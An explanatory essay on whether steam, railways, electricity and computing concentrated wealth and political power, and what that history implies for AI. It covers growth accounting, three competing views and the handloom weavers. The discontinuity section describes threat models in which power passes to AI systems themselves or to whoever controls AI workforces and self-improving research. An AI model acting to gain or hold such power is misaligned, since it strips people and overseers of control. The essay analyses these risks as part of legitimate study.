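# What steam, railways, electricity and computing tell us about AI and the concentration of power

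## General-purpose technologies and the measurement of concentration

A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). The older technologies changed who held wealth and who could influence governments. Historians still disagree about whether they concentrated wealth and political power or spread them, partly because the answer depends on which decades and which kind of concentration they measure. People disagree about AI in the same way. Some expect a small group of owners to gain lasting control of the economy and perhaps of the state, while others expect the gains to spread, as they believe the gains from steam and electricity eventually did.

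### Three tests

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in 1995. Batten (2026) summarizes it in *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. The technology must meet three tests: it spreads to most sectors, it is capable of ongoing technical improvement, and it makes other new products and processes easier to invent. Aircraft kept improving and worked closely with other technologies, but Ding and Dafoe exclude them in *Engines of power*, a study of how electricity changed armies, because aircraft engines have a limited range of uses.

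Steam qualifies as a general-purpose technology, though it took a long time to become one. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that in Britain the coal needed for a given amount of power fell from 30 pounds with the engines that preceded James Watt's to 12.5 with Watt's own, and to 2 by the early twentieth century. Steam spread across the economy more slowly. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming and most services used hardly any.

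Railways are the disputed case, because a railway does only one thing. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, still count them because nearly every industry needs transport. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that such lists were growing too long and suggested that some entries are branches of a more basic technology. Following this approach, Crafts treated railways as part of steam, since early trains ran only on steam. Either way, railways belong in a history of wealth and power, because by 1855 the capital invested in British railways equalled 30 percent of a year's national output.

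Electricity is the least controversial example of a general-purpose technology. Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, record under half a million horsepower of electric motors in American factories in 1899 and almost 34 million in 1929. For computing, only the date is hard to settle. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that nobody can name the year it became one.

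The concept has critics. The historian Alexander Field pointed out that the cotton gin, which had a single purpose, had large economic effects, while the felt-tipped pen is useful almost everywhere and made very little difference. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen has many close substitutes and so fails their own, longer list of tests, but they concede that the boundary is a matter of degree. That seems right, so we cannot predict just from the label how large a technology's effects will be, let alone who will gain from them.

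*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) applied the tests to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and computer code. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Further inventions have followed, including coding assistants, robot-control software and agents that handle medical paperwork. Surveys differ on how widely AI is used. The US Census Bureau found about 17 percent of firms using it in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 percent in November 2025 from a sample heavy with large corporations. The gap implies that large firms use AI far more than small ones do. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) put the Census share at a quarter. Baily and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive".

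### Why the effects come late

Watt patented his engine in 1769. To find out when it began to matter, Crafts used growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. Take the years 1850 to 1870. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year, and the owners of steam engines earned about 1.2 percent of national income; multiplying the two gives a contribution of roughly 0.06 percentage points a year. Steam power was also getting cheaper to supply, which added another 0.06. Repeating the exercise for railways and for other periods gives these results:

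| Period | Steam engines in industry and mining | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Percentage points added each year to the growth of output per worker in Britain. Source: Crafts.*

So steam contributed almost nothing during the classic Industrial Revolution, and its contribution peaked some 80 years or more after Watt's patent. The estimates in the table also depend heavily on whether railways are included, which is disputed. Without them, steam never added more than 0.14 points a year. Fuel was the main cause of the delay. Early low-pressure engines burned so much coal that water wheels stayed cheaper for most users, and steam did not match water as a source of power until 1830. High-pressure engines were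 not economical in textile mills until a better boiler became available in the early 1840s.

Electricity took about half as long, for a different reason. Generating stations were running in New York and London by the early 1880s, yet according to Devine (1983) steam engines still supplied around 80 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery at the turn of the century. The economic historian Paul David explained why in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* retells. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a system of shafts and belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around it and arranged them by how much power they needed rather than by the order of the work. The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything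 else, and their productivity barely changed.

The gains came when each machine got its own motor, as David and Wright describe. Factories could spread out on a single floor, with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Buildings could be lighter because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. But few owners would scrap a working factory for these benefits, and cheap power from large central stations became widely available only after about 1914. When firms built new plants in the 1920s, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by more than 5 percent a year, after three decades at less than 1 percent.

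Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimates that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth between 1899 and 1929, and 0.98 points in the 1920s alone. About 0.7 points of the 1920s figure came from the reorganisation of factories. By the same method, computing added 0.69 points a year in 1974–90 and 1.86 in the late 1990s, so the delay before a new technology raised growth was again shorter than for the one before it.

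These figures come from growth accounting, which measures what a technology contributed but not how much slower growth would have been without it, because investors would have put their money into something else. Not every country got the American result, either. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares electrification in the factories of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and finds no general productivity bonus; the gains varied widely by country and by industry. The same motors were on sale in all five countries, so something else must explain the difference.

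In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), Crafts concluded that big effects come with a lag. He also denied that the first Industrial Revolution is a template for machines ruining workers' living standards. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he expected AI to move faster than steam or electricity did, partly because rich countries have become better at exploiting new technology. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts fourteen years from breakthrough to first usable product for electricity, and six each for computing and AI. Those counts depend heavily on the chosen milestones, and a usable product is still far from a rise in national productivity. There is little evidence so far of such a rise from AI. Batten finds that British computer programming and consultancy contributed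 0.10 points a year to productivity growth in 2023–25, up from 0.01 in 2010–19. Across industries, however, the rate of AI adoption accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how much contributions changed, and Batten presents this as a correlation.

The delay matters for the history of concentration. A change in British fortunes between 1770 and 1830 is weak evidence about steam, because even in 1830 steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Ownership can also shift well before productivity does, because investors pay for railway shares or AI companies according to the profits they expect. A technology can therefore create large fortunes while its effect on output per worker is still too small to detect.

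### Four things called concentration

Writers on technology and inequality use the word "concentration" for at least four different things.

Concentration of wealth is a rise in the share of all wealth held by a small group, usually the richest 1 percent. Wealth here means what people own minus what they owe. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and patents. Market concentration is how much of an industry's sales, output or assets a few firms account for.

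Political power is the ability to decide, block or shape what a government does, whether by vote, money, office, organised refusal or force. *The Machinery of Power*, an unpublished paper on AI (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2021), defines power more broadly as one actor's influence over another's behaviour, which would include an employer's hold over an employee. The narrower definition is easier to apply to the past because elections and statutes leave records. But political power has no natural unit, so historians have to infer it from signs such as who could vote and whose bills passed.

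It is tempting to assume that the four rise and fall together. They need not. If machines take over work and the labour share falls, the extra profit may go to a few founders or to pension funds with millions of members, and only the first case concentrates wealth. A monopoly can belong to the state. The United States of the 1920s offers a real example. Factories stopped generating their own electricity and bought it: on Atack and Bateman's figures, purchased power drove 36 percent of electric motor capacity in 1909 and 64 percent in 1929. Much of the supply came from regional networks under holding companies, which exist to own controlling stakes in other companies. Yet industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, stood 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, as David and Wright report. Control over a vital input became more concentrated while workers' pay rose.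 (Pay can rise while the labour share falls, if output rises faster still, so the wage figures do not settle what happened to that measure.)

The wealth measure itself can also mislead. Suppose a country's total wealth is 100 and the richest 1 percent own half of it. After a new technology arrives, total wealth grows to 300 and the richest 1 percent's share rises to 60 percent.

| | Before | After |
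|---|---|---|
| Total wealth | 100 | 300 |
| Richest 1 percent | 50 (50 percent) | 180 (60 percent) |
| Everyone else | 50 (50 percent) | 120 (40 percent) |

Everyone else has more than twice as much wealth as before, but a smaller share of the total. It is therefore correct to say both that the technology enriched ordinary people and that it concentrated wealth. For housing, savings and security in old age, the 120 matters more. For politics, the share probably matters more, because influence is partly a contest. If both sides spend the same fixed fraction of their wealth on lobbying, the richest 1 percent used to match everyone else and can now outspend them by three to two. A lower top share does not necessarily mean that people are better off, since a war that destroys factories and mansions may reduce it while leaving everybody poorer.

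### Displacement and new tasks

Much of the argument about wages and the labour share depends on two concepts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) explains for general readers. Displacement is the loss of work when machines take over tasks that people did, as when the power loom displaced hand-loom weavers. New tasks are work that a technology creates for people, such as the jobs of telephone operators and software designers. Displacement lowers the labour share, and new tasks raise it.

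Kishtainy reports that the creation of new tasks grew stronger in the second half of the nineteenth century and in the twentieth, but that many recent digital inventions have aimed at automation instead. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses show up before job creation does. This is plausible because a firm knows which jobs it has cut, but nobody can count people in an occupation that has no name yet. Early figures will therefore tend to look worse than the final balance, though they do not guarantee that the new work will come.

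### Establishing cause

Even with good measures, it is hard to separate a technology's effects from those of other changes happening at the same time. American factories electrified in the decade when mass immigration from Europe ended. More than a million people a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, but the First World War halted this immigration and Congress then restricted it by law. Labour became scarce and expensive, and employers grew choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep them. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to the combination of electrification and the end of mass immigration. In Britain, similarly, steam made its largest contribution after Parliament had widened the vote in 1832 and opened the country to imported grain in 1846, so a rise in wages in 1860 could be due to steam, trade or political reform.

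One way forward is to compare industries within a country. The end of immigration was common to all American industries, but some adopted individual electric motors faster than others. Productivity also accelerated more in those industries. Crafts cites an estimate from this comparison that the motors account for 2.4 percentage points of manufacturing's yearly productivity growth in the 1920s, or about half of the acceleration. The weakness of this comparison is that the industries that electrified fastest may have been the ones already about to grow.

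Economic historians have two research designs for this problem. The first compares the change in places that got the technology with the change over the same period in places that did not. Suppose that weekly wages in a town rise from 10 to 14 shillings in the decade after a railway arrives, while wages in a similar town without a railway rise from 10 to 12. The second town roughly shows what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the railway is 2 shillings rather than 4. The method assumes that wages in the two towns would have risen by the same amount without the railway. Researchers check this by comparing wage trends before the line opened, but they can never prove it, and railway companies preferred towns with good prospects.

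The second design uses accidents of geography as a natural experiment, in which chance assigns a technology to some places and not others, much as a scientist would in a trial. A village may get a station because it lies on the straight line between two large cities. A district near a steep river may get cheap hydroelectric power early. If the accident decides who gets the technology and has no other effect on wages or politics, then later differences between the places that got it and those that didn't are due to the technology. Critics usually question the second condition. The steep river may have driven watermills for centuries before anyone built a power station, so the district may already have had more workshops and richer owners.

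Both designs are better at comparing places than at explaining a whole country. If a railway town grows by drawing workers and trade from its neighbour, the comparison shows a large effect even if the nation gained little. Some of the most important outcomes, such as the makeup of Parliament and the distribution of great fortunes, exist only at the national level. Historians can't observe Britain without steam, so to study these outcomes they have to compare a handful of countries that differed in many other ways.

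## Three views of what history implies for AI

Because there are so few countries to compare, people can draw very different lessons about AI from the same two centuries. Most of their arguments fall into three groups. The diffusion view is that earlier technologies eventually spread wealth and power, and that AI is likely to do the same. The institutions view is that laws, organisation and political struggle did more than the machines to determine who gained. The discontinuity view is that AI removes the conditions under which earlier technologies came to benefit most people. Each view combines a claim about the past with a forecast, and a reader can accept the first while rejecting the second.

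### The diffusion view

Nobody seems to have published the diffusion view as a formal argument. Its parts appear in Kishtainy's essay on industrial revolutions and in the work of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who restated their position in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. A general-purpose technology takes decades to change the economy, because firms, laws and habits have to change as well.
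2. Rivals copy it, so the first owners lose their lead, prices fall and most of the gain passes to customers.
3. It makes workers more productive and creates new tasks, so wages eventually rise and lasting mass unemployment does not follow.
4. AI is a technology of this kind and faces the same obstacles.

Therefore AI's gains will probably arrive late and spread widely, and societies will have time to deal with the harms.

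Kishtainy's main evidence is that two centuries of machinery did not steadily destroy jobs. If they had, only a small and shrinking group of workers would now be left, doing fewer and fewer things. The economist Nicholas Kaldor observed in the 1960s that labour's share of income had stayed fairly stable, which is hard to explain if machines only displaced people. Manuel Trajtenberg, one of the two economists who defined the general-purpose technology, wrote in *AI as the next GPT* that dismal prophecies about great technological advances "rarely come to pass". This optimism is about the economy as a whole and leaves room for many individuals to lose out, since Trajtenberg also expected many occupations to vanish and wanted schools to teach different skills.

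To see how imitation can erode an early lead, suppose a mill owner buys a machine that cuts the cost of a pound of yarn from 10 pence to 6, while every other mill still pays 10. The owner can sell at 9, take customers from the other mills and keep 3 pence on each pound. Once the other mills have the machine too, competition pushes the price towards 6 and the saving goes to whoever buys yarn. Kishtainy's example of this later stage is the spinning jenny of the 1760s, which made yarn cheaper. People bought more cloth, and weavers' wages rose until power looms took over the weaving. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects something similar with AI, because once a developer has trained a model, each further translation or summary costs almost nothing. But Makrehchi also expects a few dominant firms to capture most of the value, with open-source developers as a counterweight,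 and so does not go as far as saying that early leads will disappear.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, and that many slow steps separate a better model from a changed society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path into four stages: researchers find a method, companies build products on it, early users try them, and organisations and laws adapt. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A product that works most of the time may still be too unreliable to sell, and users need time to learn what it is good for. Self-driving cars took decades because the systems had to learn from driving on real roads, which is slow when mistakes can kill people.

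Adaptation is usually the slowest stage, as it was for the factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. A more capable AI model does not remove such obstacles. They think this would be true even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because the limits lie outside the systems.

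Adoption figures give this view some support. Narayanan reported in 2025 that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. According to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, about a quarter of American businesses now use AI, which is close to the share of workers who used computers seven years after the first personal computers went on sale. Electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the first big transmission line from Niagara Falls. So AI is spreading fast, though other technologies have spread about as quickly. The comparison is loose because a firm counts as a user if it uses AI at all.

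Radiology is the favourite example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Ethan Zuckerman reported in Prospect in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. One profession at one rich hospital is weak evidence, but it shows that someone who understands the technology can badly misjudge the job.

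Others who hold this view apply it to jobs and regulation. The Future Skills Centre's *Artificial intelligence and employment* reviews expert opinion and early evidence and finds that AI's effects on jobs are unlikely to differ much from those of earlier innovations. A commentary from the think tank CEPA argues that regulators left steam and electricity alone until particular dangers became visible, that incomes, leisure and life expectancy rose, and that governments should therefore be slow to legislate on AI.

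A technology can spread slowly and still end up in few hands. The work on speed limits is therefore much stronger evidence that societies will have time to adjust than that the gains will spread. The diffusion view's evidence that the gains will spread has to come from what happened to prices, wages and early leads.

### The institutions view

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made the best-known case for the institutions view in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. They agree that most people today live far better than their ancestors did. They deny that this happened automatically. With some help from other writers, their argument goes:

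1. A new machine raises wages only if it makes employers want more workers and if those workers can bargain for a share of the gain. Many machines fail on one count or both.
2. The people who pay for machines choose which ones engineers build, and they choose with their own interests in mind.
3. Owners turn wealth into political influence, which helps them keep the gains and leave the costs with the people they displace.
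4. Gains became widely shared where workers and voters organised and forced owners to share them.
5. A small number of companies now steer AI, and the organisations that once restrained owners are weak.

Therefore AI will concentrate wealth and political power unless people build new restraints.

Output per worker can rise without raising wages, contrary to a common intuition. Suppose a workshop has 100 people sewing 1,000 coats a week. The owner installs machines, and 20 people now make the same 1,000 coats, so output per worker rises from 10 coats to 50. But if the machines do nearly all the sewing, a twenty-first worker would add almost nothing, and the owner has no reason to offer higher wages to attract one. Wages tend to follow the output that one more worker would add, which economists call the marginal product of labour, while productivity statistics measure average output per worker.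 If the machines had instead let each person sew faster, and cheaper coats had sold in much larger numbers, an extra worker would have been worth more than before and wages would have risen.

Even then, workers might not share in the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson use the example of medieval Europe, where better mills and farming methods enriched lords and the Church but left most peasants about as poor as before, because serfs had no way to demand a share. They credit rising living standards in the industrial period to citizens and workers who challenged the elite's choices. So in their account, the long rise in wages, the diffusion view's best evidence, came from successful pressure.

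Developers make choices about a technology before anyone installs it. Kishtainy reports that Acemoglu and Restrepo would like them to build AI that adds to the demand for labour, such as tools for individual tuition or treatment that would require more teachers and doctors. They also think firms can automate so much that it hurts productivity. In the diffusion view, the main uncertainty is how long a technology takes to spread. In this view, it is also uncertain which version will spread, and Johnson worries about who decides. He argued in the IMF's magazine in June 2025 that when a select few control innovation, it can serve their interests and undermine the institutions that made it possible.

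Third Bit's *AI Happens* (2026) applies the argument to those who lost out. When a steel mill or textile factory closed, the town that had grown up around it lost people, services and tax revenue at the same time. These towns did not become technology hubs, and many never recovered. The blog cites an estimate by Acemoglu that automation accounts for roughly half of the rise in American income inequality since 1980, and it attributes the unfair division of losses to the greater political power of the machines' owners. The estimate alone does not show that political power was the cause, because automation could widen the income gap without owners having any special influence over the government. Income inequality is also different from the share of wealth that the richest 1 percent hold.

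The Gilded Age, the American decades of great fortunes and corruption after 1870, is the usual example of the link between wealth and politics. *AI’s railroad to corruption* (Zuckerman, November 2026) compares it with the present. The transcontinental railway cut the journey between the east coast and California from about three months by wagon to under four days, and it let western farmers sell corn and cattle to eastern cities. These gains were real and widespread, but in the same years a few industrialists formed trusts (alliances that let them charge monopoly prices) and bribed politicians not to intervene. The reforms of the Progressive Era, such as the secret ballot and the ballot initiative, came decades later.

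Zuckerman sees the same conditions in AI, on which investors may spend a larger share of national output than they did on the railways. Students could start Facebook in a college dormitory, but training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so only the best-financed companies can try. Railway owners could make land valuable or worthless by choosing where to lay track, and AI companies may gain a less visible influence over people's choices as more people rely on AI to find information. The companies also employ many lobbyists to defend their use of authors' work as training data. Zuckerman calls concentration likely, "if not inevitable".

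CEPA's commentary presents the patience of nineteenth-century regulators as a success, whereas in Zuckerman's account the same patience left Americans with a generation of corrupt government. Both could be true, since waiting may have helped output while harming politics. Makrehchi argues that social tension came from the concentration of ownership rather than from factories themselves, a point many holders of the diffusion view could accept. If that is right, a forecast about AI has to cover who will own it and who will be able to stop them, which can't be worked out from the history of the machines alone.

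### The discontinuity view

People who hold the discontinuity view can accept nearly everything in the other two accounts of the past. They think the good outcomes all had a common cause, which AI could remove.

1. Ordinary people gained a share of wealth and a say in government largely because owners and rulers needed their work, their taxes and their military service.
2. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others that only people could do, so this need survived every wave of invention.
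3. AI may come to do nearly every task more cheaply than people can, including the new tasks that it creates.
4. Income would then flow to the owners of AI, governments would live on taxes from AI companies, and strikes and refusals to serve would lose their force.
5. People without leverage would struggle to win or defend the laws that restrained owners in the past.

Therefore the long record of shared gains is a poor guide to AI, and power could become more concentrated than ever before, perhaps permanently.

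Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most careful version. They argue that people keep an economy or a state serving them in two ways. People do this deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It also happens without anyone intending it, because the whole system depends on human labour and judgment. Farmers and shippers supply coffee to drinkers they have never met because the drinkers have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that we underrate this dependence because nobody has seen an economy without it.

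Their example of an ordinary machine is the calculator. It took over arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sums to do and what the answers meant. AI systems increasingly both calculate and reason about when to calculate. If that continues across most mental work, a displaced clerk can't move up to a more demanding job, because an AI system can do that job too.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on governments. Suppose a government collects 100 in taxes, 80 from wages and 20 from profits. A general strike threatens most of its budget, and healthier and better-educated workers pay more tax. After automation, it collects three times as much, with 30 from wages and 270 from a few AI companies. The same strike now threatens only a tenth of its revenue, and the government has much more reason to heed the companies. Citizens can still vote, but the government has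 less financial reason to please them.

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, argues that automation could reverse the spread of democracy. Dictatorship has been the norm for nearly all of recorded history, and democracy spread at roughly the same time as industry. If industrial economies gave elites reasons to accept democracy, automation could remove those reasons. Labour would be worth less, and poorer voters would demand more redistribution, making democracy more expensive for the rich. Garfinkel is wary of all theories about why democracy spread, because they are very hard to confirm. This is a weakness in the argument, since it depends on one of those theories being true.

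In the later and more historical *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) finds that general-purpose technologies usually bring broad, gradual economic, military and political change. This fits the diffusion view. But if AI eventually replaces people in most kinds of work, the closest comparisons would be the Industrial Revolution as a whole and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, rather than electricity and the computer. Garfinkel describes what would follow from such automation but does not claim that history shows it is coming.

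*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that AI might soon concentrate power to an extreme degree. It accepts that earlier machines also shifted power. The printing press moved some from the Church to city merchants, and factory machinery moved some from landowners to capitalists. It argues that AI differs because it could automate many kinds of work at once. In a 2023 survey it cites, AI researchers gave an even chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but when asked when AI would automate every occupation, they said 2116. A 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that the forecasts are not very reliable, and they predate much of the recent progress in AI.

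80,000 Hours also notes that large undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Leaders have to persuade these people that the project is acceptable, or at least tolerable. A leader with an AI workforce would not have to, whether in a company or an army. The first company to automate AI research might also pull far ahead of its rivals, because each generation of systems would help build the next. The journalist Derek Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but did not improve themselves.

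The two main sources for this view disagree about where the power would go. 80,000 Hours fears that it would go to a small group of people who control the best AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues think that much of it could pass to the AI systems themselves, without anyone seizing it. In their account, firms that kept close human control would lose to firms that let AI make the decisions, and households might stay comfortable for a long time while their influence declined. If so, the competition between companies that the diffusion view relies on to spread the gains would speed up the loss of human control.

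### Common ground

The people who hold these three views agree more than their arguments suggest, and all of them think AI is a very important technology. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that readers take "normal" to mean minor. They compare AI with electricity at the start of their original essay, and they expect its effects on labour to be large by economists' standards. Narayanan predicts in his slides that most future work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control, which would redefine work as completely as the Industrial Revolution did.

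No one disputes that the transition can be cruel, either. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Robert Allen, whose data suggest that British wages stagnated for decades while output per worker rose. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that the harm from the agricultural and industrial revolutions lasted for generations. A reader could accept the whole diffusion view and still find it alarming, because the benefits may take longer than a working life to arrive.

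Most of these writers also deny that technology alone settles the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism, and Narayanan tells policymakers to worry more about "unchecked capitalism" than about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Kishtainy ends by calling technology a social choice. These ideas also belong to the institutions view. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly says that the consequences depend on who owns the infrastructure, how markets work and what governments regulate, as well as on what AI can do. Zuckerman, who makes the Gilded Age comparison, was "deeply sympathetic" to AI as normal technology a year earlier and objected mainly to the word "normal". On the other side, 80,000 Hours concedes that power might stay distributed, for instance if existing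 democratic institutions respond well or if AI's abilities turn out to have a low ceiling.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to describe the world beyond a certain horizon. They argue that someone in 1780 could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens grants that they are probably closer to right about whether the job market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but thinks this is the wrong question. So the diffusion view could be correct for the next decade or two, and the discontinuity view after that. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

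We also can't decide between the views by looking at who uses AI. Makrehchi finds that the use of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones spread quickly to almost everyone, while production stayed with a few large firms. An optimist who cites the widespread use and a pessimist who cites the concentrated production can therefore both describe the same industry accurately.

### Five points of disagreement

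Five questions remain. The first three are about the past, and the historical record should at least narrow the range of reasonable answers. The other two are about AI, and although history can show what mattered before, it cannot show what AI will be able to do.

1. **Did wealth concentrate because of the technology?** On the diffusion view, new machines made some people very rich for a while, and then competition wore the advantage away. Holders of the institutions view expect fortunes to have lasted wherever owners faced no organised opposition. Top wealth shares by themselves can't decide between them, because land, overseas assets and two world wars moved those shares as well. The useful evidence is about timing and about particular fortunes: whether the owners of the new technology pulled ahead, and whether they or their heirs stayed there.

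2. **Did political power follow?** The Gilded Age suggests that it did, since owners of railways and trusts bought influence. Yet the vote also spread during the industrial period, and ordinary people gained power that few of their ancestors had held. Each view has its own explanation of how both could happen. Prosperity might have made people more able to demand rights, or political movements might have won the vote against the resistance of the wealthy. Or elites might have given way because they could not run factories and armies without cooperation. The last explanation carries the most weight for AI, because it is the one that automation would overturn.

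3. **Did policy change the result?** If unions, taxes, schools and regulation made the difference, then countries with the same machines and different rules should have ended up with different distributions of wealth. If the diffusion view is right, the differences should be modest and should fade. The order of events matters too. A law that came after wages had already begun to rise cannot have started the rise, though it may have kept it going. And even an effective policy may be hard to repeat, if it depended on workers who could threaten to stop work.

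4. **Will people still be needed?** Kishtainy doubts that AI will make them obsolete, and cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus for whether such a break is approaching. Most of the conditions were far from being met. Much of the economy is physical, and AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people can lose most of their leverage long before the last job goes. How much work has to remain for workers to keep their bargaining power is therefore as important as whether any remains. Makrehchi suggests a practical sign to watch: if labour markets, schools and laws adjust within years, AI resembles earlier technologies, and if change overwhelms them within months, it does not.

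5. **Will ownership of AI be narrower?** The cost of training a leading model favours a few rich companies, and a firm that automated its own research might become impossible to catch. 80,000 Hours also describes how the opposite could happen. Developers may come to rely less on expensive training runs and more on computing power at the moment of use, which would let more companies compete at the frontier. Strong competition could also put capable AI in most people's hands. The answer changes what the loss of jobs would mean. If machines did nearly all the work and everyone owned a share of them, people could live on dividends, though they would have lost the power to strike. If a few people owned the machines and still needed workers, the result might look like the Gilded Age, which reformers eventually brought to an end. The outcome that 80,000 Hours fears most requires narrow ownership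 and dispensable workers together.

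## Wages and wealth in the age of steam and railways

Cotton was one of the first British industries to put machines into factories. Its handloom weavers prospered from the earlier machines, but later ones ruined them. Their story is the most common historical warning about AI, but it covers pay in only one trade. Historians need national wage series, records of estates left at death, censuses and tax returns to find out whether steam and railways concentrated wealth across a whole country.

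### The handloom weavers

Spinners turn raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn yarn into cloth. Inventors mechanised spinning first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours by hand in the early eighteenth century. It took 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's spinning mule in 1780, and 300 hours with power-assisted mules around 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but weavers still worked by hand at home, so merchants needed many more of them. People took up weaving, including former spinners, because it was easy to learn and needed little equipment. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, puts the number of handloom weavers at 37,000 in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805.

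*The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) explains how hand weavers' high pay helped to destroy their trade. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 without making a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded in 1803 with a loom that passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, averaged over the working day, while a good hand weaver managed 65. It could compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women to operate it for less than hand weavers earned. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let one weaver and an assistant tend two looms. If hand weavers had earned less, a loom this slow would have lost money, and inventors would have had to spend much more on development before anyone could use it. By 1836 power looms were making about 100 passes a minute.

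Hand weavers' pay had collapsed long before then. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* puts their average earnings at 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 in 1820, while factory workers earned around 120 throughout. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, the weavers' real wages (pay relative to prices) more than halved over those years.

Most weavers stayed in the trade anyway. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* gives several reasons. Cotton factories grew too slowly to hire many of them, spinning was already mechanised, and repairing power looms employed few people. Many weavers also refused factory jobs that paid better, because the conditions were dangerous and they would lose control of their time. Hand weavers outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833, but by 1850 only 43,000 hand weavers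 were left.

The power loom probably explains only part of the collapse. Allen finds that few firms installed power looms in the first two decades of the century, yet pay had more than halved by 1820. The number of weavers had grown more than sixfold in forty years, so they were also competing with one another for work. Better looms then ended any chance of a recovery. Steam mattered even less in these early years, because it was not yet cheaper than water power. So although the weavers' experience is good evidence of what automation can do to a trade, we can learn little from it about the effects of steam.

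The collapse may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* conceding that a machine could raise its owners' income while making workers redundant. Acemoglu and Johnson think events persuaded him, because he had already rejected the same argument when the writer John Barton put it to him in 1817. Ricardo had since entered Parliament, where he heard the weavers' complaints. In August 1819 cavalry in Manchester charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding political reform, many of them angry about weavers' pay. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has found a statement by Ricardo that confirms it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues read the new chapter as a milder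 concession, in which Ricardo still expected higher productivity to raise saving and eventually the demand for labour.

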